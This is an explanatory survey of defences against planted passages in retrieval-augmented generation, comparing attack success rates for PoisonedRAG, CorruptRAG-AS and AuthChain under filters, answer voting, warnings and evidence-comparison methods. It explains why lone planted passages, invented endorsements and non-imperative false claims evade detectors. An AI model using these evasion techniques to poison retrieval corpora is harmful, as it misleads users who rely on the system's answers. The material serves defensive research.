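Clustering filters detect planted passages by their similarity to each other. An attacker who writes several passages for one question tends to repeat the same claim in similar words, so the passages' embeddings lie close together. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) clusters the whole corpus and removes texts that are grouped too tightly.

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) screens the retrieved passages in two stages. The first stage sorts them into two groups by their embeddings and uses word overlap to decide whether a group looks planted. In the second, the model writes out the information it already has about the question, compares this with the remaining passages, discards material that conflicts or looks malicious, and answers from whichever source seems more reliable.

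A lone passage has no companion to resemble. It ends up in a group by itself or with clean passages, and removing a mixed group would also remove genuine evidence. Zhou and colleagues therefore designed the first stage to leave a lone passage in place for the second stage to handle. These are the ASRs for one PoisonedRAG passage with Mistral-Nemo-12B:

| Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
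|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 51% | 43% |
| TrustRAG, first stage only | 54% | 40% | 44% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 13% | 11% | 12% |

Most of the protection comes from the second stage, which requires a model with some existing knowledge of the subject. This model answered 57% to 70% of the questions correctly without retrieval.

Clustering is less likely to catch a lone passage than a group of them. Jung and colleagues ran CorruptRAG-AS against TrustRAG on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, and the attack succeeded 30.0% of the time with one planted passage per question and 8.3% of the time with ten. The success rate fell because the extra passages made the attack easier to filter out.

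### Answering from each passage separately

Another approach limits the effect of the planted passage without trying to identify it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, in which the model answers from each passage separately, or from small groups of passages, and the system then combines the answers. In the keyword version, the system extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It gives only the frequent keywords to the model, which writes the final answer without seeing the passages again.

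Suppose the system retrieves five passages about the Merrow Point lighthouse and has the model answer from one at a time:

| Passage | Separate answer |
|---|---|
| Harbour history | 1874 |
| Guide to local lighthouses | 1874 |
| Shipwrecks | I don't know |
| Keeper's cottage | I don't know |
| Planted passage | 1901 |

"1874" appears in two answers and "1901" in one. If the system keeps only keywords that appear in at least two answers, the model receives 1874. The planted passage can influence only one of the five answers, and repeating a keyword within that answer doesn't raise its count. Calling other sources outdated doesn't help the attacker either, because the model never reads the planted passage alongside them.

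This limit lets Xiang and colleagues prove, for some questions, that the final answer will stay correct whatever text the attacker inserts and wherever it ranks, even if the attacker knows everything about the system. Their main tests allow one malicious passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a benchmark of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack and was guaranteed to answer 38% correctly under any such attack. Its answers to the other questions may still withstand many real attacks.

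The guarantee holds only up to the assumed number of malicious passages, and it requires enough genuine evidence. If only the harbour history gave the opening year, 1874 and 1901 would each be counted once, so a threshold of two would discard both and a threshold of one would keep both. Xiang and colleagues point out that the problem is solvable from the passages alone only when useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones. That is often not the case on Natural Questions, where the top five passages usually include only one correct passage.

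Separating the passages can also cause errors on multi-hop questions. In the Carrow town hall example, the planted passage answers the question by itself but neither genuine article does, so separation may remove the correct answer and leave the false one.

Two studies tested the keyword version with Llama-3.1-8B and one planted passage per question:

| Attack against RobustRAG | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
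|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (Zhou and colleagues) | 50% | 27% | 19% |
| CorruptRAG-AS (Jung and colleagues) | 50.5% | 29.5% | 20.4% |

Both attacks did best on HotpotQA, the multi-hop benchmark. CorruptRAG's usual lead over PoisonedRAG also nearly disappears, which is expected if CorruptRAG's advantage comes from discrediting other passages that the model reads at the same time. Korn's debate system, in which each copy of the model starts from one passage, produced a similar result, but the two studies used different questions, so the close match may be partly luck.

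### Mentioning the false answer and endorsing it

String matching also counts answers that mention the target only to reject it. This matters more once a defence is in place, because some defences make the model discuss conflicting evidence. Dahal and Xiong scored answers by string matching and also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer endorsed the target. They tested three defences with Llama-3-8B: TrustRAG, the keyword version of RobustRAG, and a prompt that warned the model about unreliable evidence. The table gives the counts per 100 questions with one planted PoisonedRAG passage.

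| Defence | HotpotQA: target string | HotpotQA: endorsed | Natural Questions: target string | Natural Questions: endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| Cautionary prompt | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |

Measured by string matching, TrustRAG produced no net reduction in successful attacks on HotpotQA, because it removed the target string from 20 answers and introduced it into 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers and confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the defended answer mentioned the target while questioning or rejecting the planted evidence. When success was measured by whether the answer was judged to endorse the target, TrustRAG cut successful attacks from 35 to 11.

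The judged figures are better evidence of whether a defence works, but they are not exact. GPT-4o-mini returned "uncertain" for 9 of the undefended HotpotQA answers and 10 of the TrustRAG ones. In a sample that people also labelled, its definite verdicts matched theirs in 64 of 69 cases. Dahal and Xiong also adapted the defences to a common set-up, so the original systems may perform differently.

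The comparison of attack budgets holds when measured by judged endorsement. With TrustRAG in place, five planted passages led to 9 endorsements on HotpotQA and 2 on Natural Questions, slightly fewer than one passage did.

### Warnings and instruction detectors

The cautionary prompt made things worse, raising endorsements on HotpotQA from 35 to 61. The experiment does not show why. One possibility is that a general warning gives the model no way to tell which passage is unreliable, and a passage that repeats the question and answers it directly may look like the safest choice.

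More specific warnings did little against CorruptRAG. Zhang and colleagues added a line to GPT-4-turbo's prompt telling it to ignore any instructions that followed. On Natural Questions, this lowered the ASR of prompt injection from 78% to 63%, but that of CorruptRAG-AS stayed at 94%. The warning didn't apply to CorruptRAG's text, which makes a false claim without giving an explicit order.

Instruction detectors fail for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check every retrieved passage for explicit instructions and removed the passages it flagged. On Natural Questions, the detector caught 95% of the planted instructions but only 10% of the CorruptRAG passages. On HotpotQA and MS MARCO, it caught none of the CorruptRAG passages. The CorruptRAG attack still succeeded on at least 92% of questions in each of the three benchmarks.

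The detector's false alarm rate is unclear. Zhang and colleagues report that the detector wrongly flagged about 1% of clean passages in the prompt-injection tests and about 20% in the CorruptRAG tests, even though the clean passages should have been almost the same in both.

Jung and colleagues tested a broader check, using an OpenAI model built for safety classification to judge whether each passage was legitimate evidence for the question. With this filter in place, one CorruptRAG-AS passage still succeeded on 75.2% of HotpotQA questions with GPT-5.4-mini and 55.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

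### Making the model compare its evidence

Two other defences leave all the passages in the prompt and change how the model reasons about them. *InstructRAG* (2024) teaches a model, through worked examples or further training, to explain how the retrieved documents support an answer. *Astute RAG* (2024) addresses conflicts between retrieved text and the model's internal knowledge. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), the model first writes passages from memory, then groups them with the retrieved ones by whether they agree. It proposes an answer for each group and chooses the most reliable, partly by how many sources support it.

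*One Shot Dominance* tested both defences against one planted passage per question. These are the ASRs averaged over its six models:

| Attack and defence | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, no defence | 59.5% | 44.8% | 56.2% |
| PoisonedRAG, InstructRAG | 35.5% | 28.8% | 29.0% |
| PoisonedRAG, Astute RAG | 15.7% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| AuthChain, no defence | 87.0% | 81.5% | 77.8% |
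| AuthChain, InstructRAG | 46.0% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| AuthChain, Astute RAG | 41.2% | 29.2% | 29.2% |

As the paper emphasises, AuthChain beat the other attacks under both defences, but each defence cut AuthChain's success rate by roughly half or more. Astute RAG was the stronger defence, and with DeepSeek-V3 it reduced AuthChain's success rate to 11% on MS MARCO and Natural Questions.

AuthChain may have kept its lead because it gives InstructRAG complete reasoning and an invented endorsement to cite, whereas a PoisonedRAG passage offers only an unsupported claim. *One Shot Dominance* may also overstate the attack success rates, because it used string matching, which can count answers the model mentions but rejects, and both defences encourage the model to discuss such answers.

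On HotpotQA, AuthChain also lowered the average share of correct answers from 80% to 51% with InstructRAG and from 77% to 53% with Astute RAG.

### The cost to ordinary answers

A defence that discards or distrusts passages can also make answers worse when there is no attack. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of TrustRAG, Mistral-Nemo-12B had the same clean accuracy with the full defence as without it on all three benchmarks. But the model could answer most of the questions from memory, so this result may not show that TrustRAG is harmless.

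Jung and colleagues repeated the test on NeoQA, a benchmark about invented news events that no model could have learned in training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 3.3% of the questions correctly without retrieval and 29.1% with it. Adding TrustRAG lowered accuracy to 5.8%, because the filter removed 91% of the retrieved passages even though none was planted. Genuine articles about the same event probably resemble one another enough to look like a coordinated attack. Changing the filter's threshold never raised accuracy above 12.6%. A local-history website would face a similar problem with a minor lighthouse, because its articles on the lighthouse may repeat the same few facts and the model may know nothing else about it.

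RobustRAG's effect on clean accuracy varied by benchmark. In Xiang and colleagues' RealtimeQA test, accuracy rose from 69% to 71%. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with Mistral-Nemo-12B, it fell from 78% to 54% on HotpotQA, from 69% to 57% on Natural Questions and from 82% to 72% on MS MARCO. The large loss on HotpotQA is consistent with multi-hop questions being difficult to answer from separate passages.

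Searching for the copied question had a much smaller effect on clean accuracy. Jung and colleagues found that accuracy changed by less than 1 point on HotpotQA and Natural Questions and fell by 2.5 to 3.3 points on MS MARCO. MS MARCO's short web-search questions may be more likely to appear word for word on a genuine page.

Dahal and Xiong tested TrustRAG's effect on 200 clean questions per benchmark, but the results were inconclusive. GPT-4o-mini rated the correctness of 147 HotpotQA responses and 139 Natural Questions responses as uncertain. Some of the drop in endorsements under TrustRAG may therefore come from answers that were merely vague.

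Even a 1% false alarm rate can be a burden when attacks are rare. If a system receives 10,000 questions a day and ten of them are under attack, a score-gap detector with that rate would flag about 100 clean prompts and at most ten real attacks. If the system refuses to answer any flagged prompt, an attacker can also block a correct answer by planting a conspicuous passage. Removing only the suspicious passage would avoid this, but Dahal and Xiong did not test that approach.

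### Checking where a passage came from

All these defences assess a passage by its text, its score or its agreement with other sources, and none establishes who wrote it. When an obscure fact has only one genuine source, a planted passage may look just as plausible, and the model has no internal knowledge to tell the two apart. The system then needs information from outside the passages.

*One Shot Dominance* recommends checking new information against trusted sources before adding it to a corpus, and examining where the evidence comes from instead of accepting an authoritative statement. If a passage states that a maritime heritage institute confirmed the year 1901, a maintainer could look for the institute's own publication. The paper also suggests searching the wider internet for new claims, though the results might include other pages by the same attacker. The paper's experiments do not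 test any of these measures.

Details in a passage about its own origin are poor evidence, because the attacker writes them. Xiang and colleagues similarly exclude timestamps and search rankings from their analysis because attackers can manipulate both. The system's operator could keep a more useful record, showing which account or website supplied the passage and when it entered the corpus. The operator could then require a second, independent source before a new contribution overrides an established answer. This would also delay genuine corrections, so it suits stable facts, such as the year a lighthouse opened, better than breaking news.

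Provenance records would also help find attackers who target many questions, because their passages may come from one account and share similar wording. *One Shot Dominance* suggests monitoring for repeated authoritative templates, which would easily catch CorruptRAG-AS because it reuses the same sentences for every question. An attacker who targets only one question leaves no such pattern.
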